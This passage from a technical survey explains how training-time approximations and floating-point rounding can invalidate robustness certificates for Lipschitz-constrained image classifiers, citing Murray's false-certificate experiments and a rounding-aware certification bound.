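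Orthogonal matrices are the hardest case for Gram iteration, because no singular value dominates. For an exactly orthogonal matrix of width 2,048, the bound after 12 steps is still 0.09% too high. A 32-layer LipNeXt network of that width multiplies by 96 such matrices, so the combined bound would be about 9% too high. When W is nearly orthogonal, it is better to compute E = WᵀW − I, because the spectral norm of W is at most √(1 + ‖E‖), which is then very close to 1. This takes one matrix product per weight matrix.

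### Errors left over from training

As with Parseval networks, dividing the margin by a constant measured after training can repair a certificate without changing any predictions. Whether this is necessary depends on the layer.

**Power iteration inside a layer** can push the layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. The convex potential layer (CPL) amplifies the error because its formula divides by the square of the estimated norm. If the true norm is 1.05 times the estimate, the layer's Jacobian can have the eigenvalue 1 − 2 · 1.05² ≈ −1.2, so a 5% error in the norm becomes a 20% error in the constant.

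Truncating the exponential series can make a rotation shorten or stretch vectors. For a rotation by 1 radian, the first five terms, counting the identity, shorten vectors by 0.6%, which doesn't invalidate a certificate. For 3 radians, the same five terms stretch vectors by 50%. With 12 terms, the number SOC uses at inference, the stretch at 3 radians is 0.1%. SOC also normalises its kernel before applying the series, which limits the rotation angles.

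Stopping **Björck iteration** early does not invalidate the certificate. Each step replaces a singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, which lies between −1 and 1 when s is between 0 and 2. If all singular values start in that range, the layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz after one step, apart from rounding. Stopping early only leaves some singular values below 1, which makes the certificate looser.

After L-BFGS, the distances between rows in the unitary-gradient network's unbounded last layer differ from 1 by about 0.00001, so the certified radius is off by at most about 0.001%.

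**Low precision** affects LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. The optimiser resets the weights to orthogonal matrices at the end of each epoch, but the stored values are still rounded. For an orthogonal matrix of width 2,048, rounding the entries to float32, the standard 32-bit format, can raise the spectral norm by at most 0.0003%, while rounding them to bfloat16 could raise it by up to 18%. The rounding errors mostly cancel, so the real increase is probably far smaller, but only a measurement can confirm this.

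| Source of error | Repair after training | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Bound the norms by Gram iteration | Seconds to minutes for the fully connected networks Murray tested |
| Truncated series | Measure the singular values of the final convolution | Exact decomposition for small images, faster spectral methods for large ones |
| Björck stopped early | None needed for a valid radius | – |
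| L-BFGS stopped early | Divide each score gap by the measured distance between the two rows | 45 distances for ten classes |
| Low-precision training | Compute WᵀW − I in higher precision for every weight matrix | One matrix product per matrix |

The measurements have errors too. The tests in *Orthogonium*, by Boissin and colleagues, accept singular values within 0.0001 to 0.005 of 1, depending on the method. If the largest singular value in each of 20 layers were 1.005, the network's Lipschitz constant could reach 1.10, so passing such a test doesn't justify assuming a constant of exactly 1.

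Checking the weights also can't reveal an error in an activation function. Boissin and colleagues tested activation functions by checking their Jacobians and found that the published code for one, HouseHolder, omitted a factor of 1/√2. The function was therefore √2-Lipschitz, and ten of them in sequence could make the network's true Lipschitz constant 32 times the assumed one. Correcting the formula brought the Jacobian's singular values to within 0.00001 of 1.

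### Rounding while the network runs

Even if every layer's constant is correct, the program's computed scores are not a Lipschitz function of the input, because of rounding. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a program adds one million to 0.718 and then subtracts it, the result is 0.6875, but for 0.719 it is 0.75. A change of 0.001 in the input therefore changes the result by 0.0625. Two inputs even closer together can produce the same jump, so no finite constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change.

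*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. The errors ranged from 10⁻¹³ to 10³. The paper proposed interval arithmetic as a remedy, which replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain the exact value. A certifier can then report the lower end of the radius's range. Murray points out that the attack exploits rounding in the certifier's own computation, which the Dafny program avoids by using exact fractions.

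Rounding errors in the network can also make certificates false. Murray, a co-author of the Dafny certifier, found that the looseness of Lipschitz bounds doesn't always absorb these errors. For each of the three networks tested with that certifier, he found 30 false certificates, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, with pixels restricted to the 256 standard levels, his attack found none.

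The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that large intermediate values cancelled but their rounding errors remained. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the Dafny certifier's method still certified 9,549 test images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of them, he found an image within that distance that the network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't detect the difference, because the altered network has the same Lipschitz constants and, when computed without rounding, almost the same margins.

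Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let E₀ bound the error in the computed margin at the input x, and let E₁ bound it at every input within ε of x. For any such input x′:

1. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus E₁.
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus Lε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus E₀.

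The class therefore can't change if

computed margin at x − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0

for every rival class. With a margin of 0.7, L = 1 and E₀ = E₁ = 0.01, the certificate covers any ε below 0.68. To bound the errors, the method goes through the network layer by layer. It multiplies the error from the previous layer by roughly the spectral norm and adds the new rounding error, which grows with the layer's width and the size of its inputs. It also checks that no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold.

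The next table shows certified robust accuracy for the same three networks. The last column uses an additional run in float64 to measure some of the errors instead of assuming the worst case:

| Dataset and radius | GloRo code | Exact arithmetic | With float32 rounding bounds | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.41% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.57% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
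| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.17% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, which is about 207 times the radius. On a handwriting dataset where this ratio was 35, a network with the same architecture lost only 0.8 points. Most of the CIFAR-10 loss probably comes from conservative bounds, since the attack on the unaltered network found no false certificate at this radius.

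In float64, allowing for rounding removed no certificates from any of the networks. In float16, a 16-bit format, the method certified nothing. The bounds become useless once the layer width times the format's relative rounding error reaches 1. For LipNeXt at width 2,048, this product would be 8 if all sums used bfloat16. Many processors add up 16-bit products in float32, which reduces the error, but Murray leaves that case to future work. Running the trained LipNeXt network in float64 would make its certificates easier to check, but they would then apply only to the float64 version.

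Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier he ran is an unverified Python program. The program's exact-arithmetic part reproduced the Dafny certifier's outputs on the three image networks. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which specialised hardware doesn't always follow. Murray cites Szász and co-workers, who built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order of summation or numerical precision.
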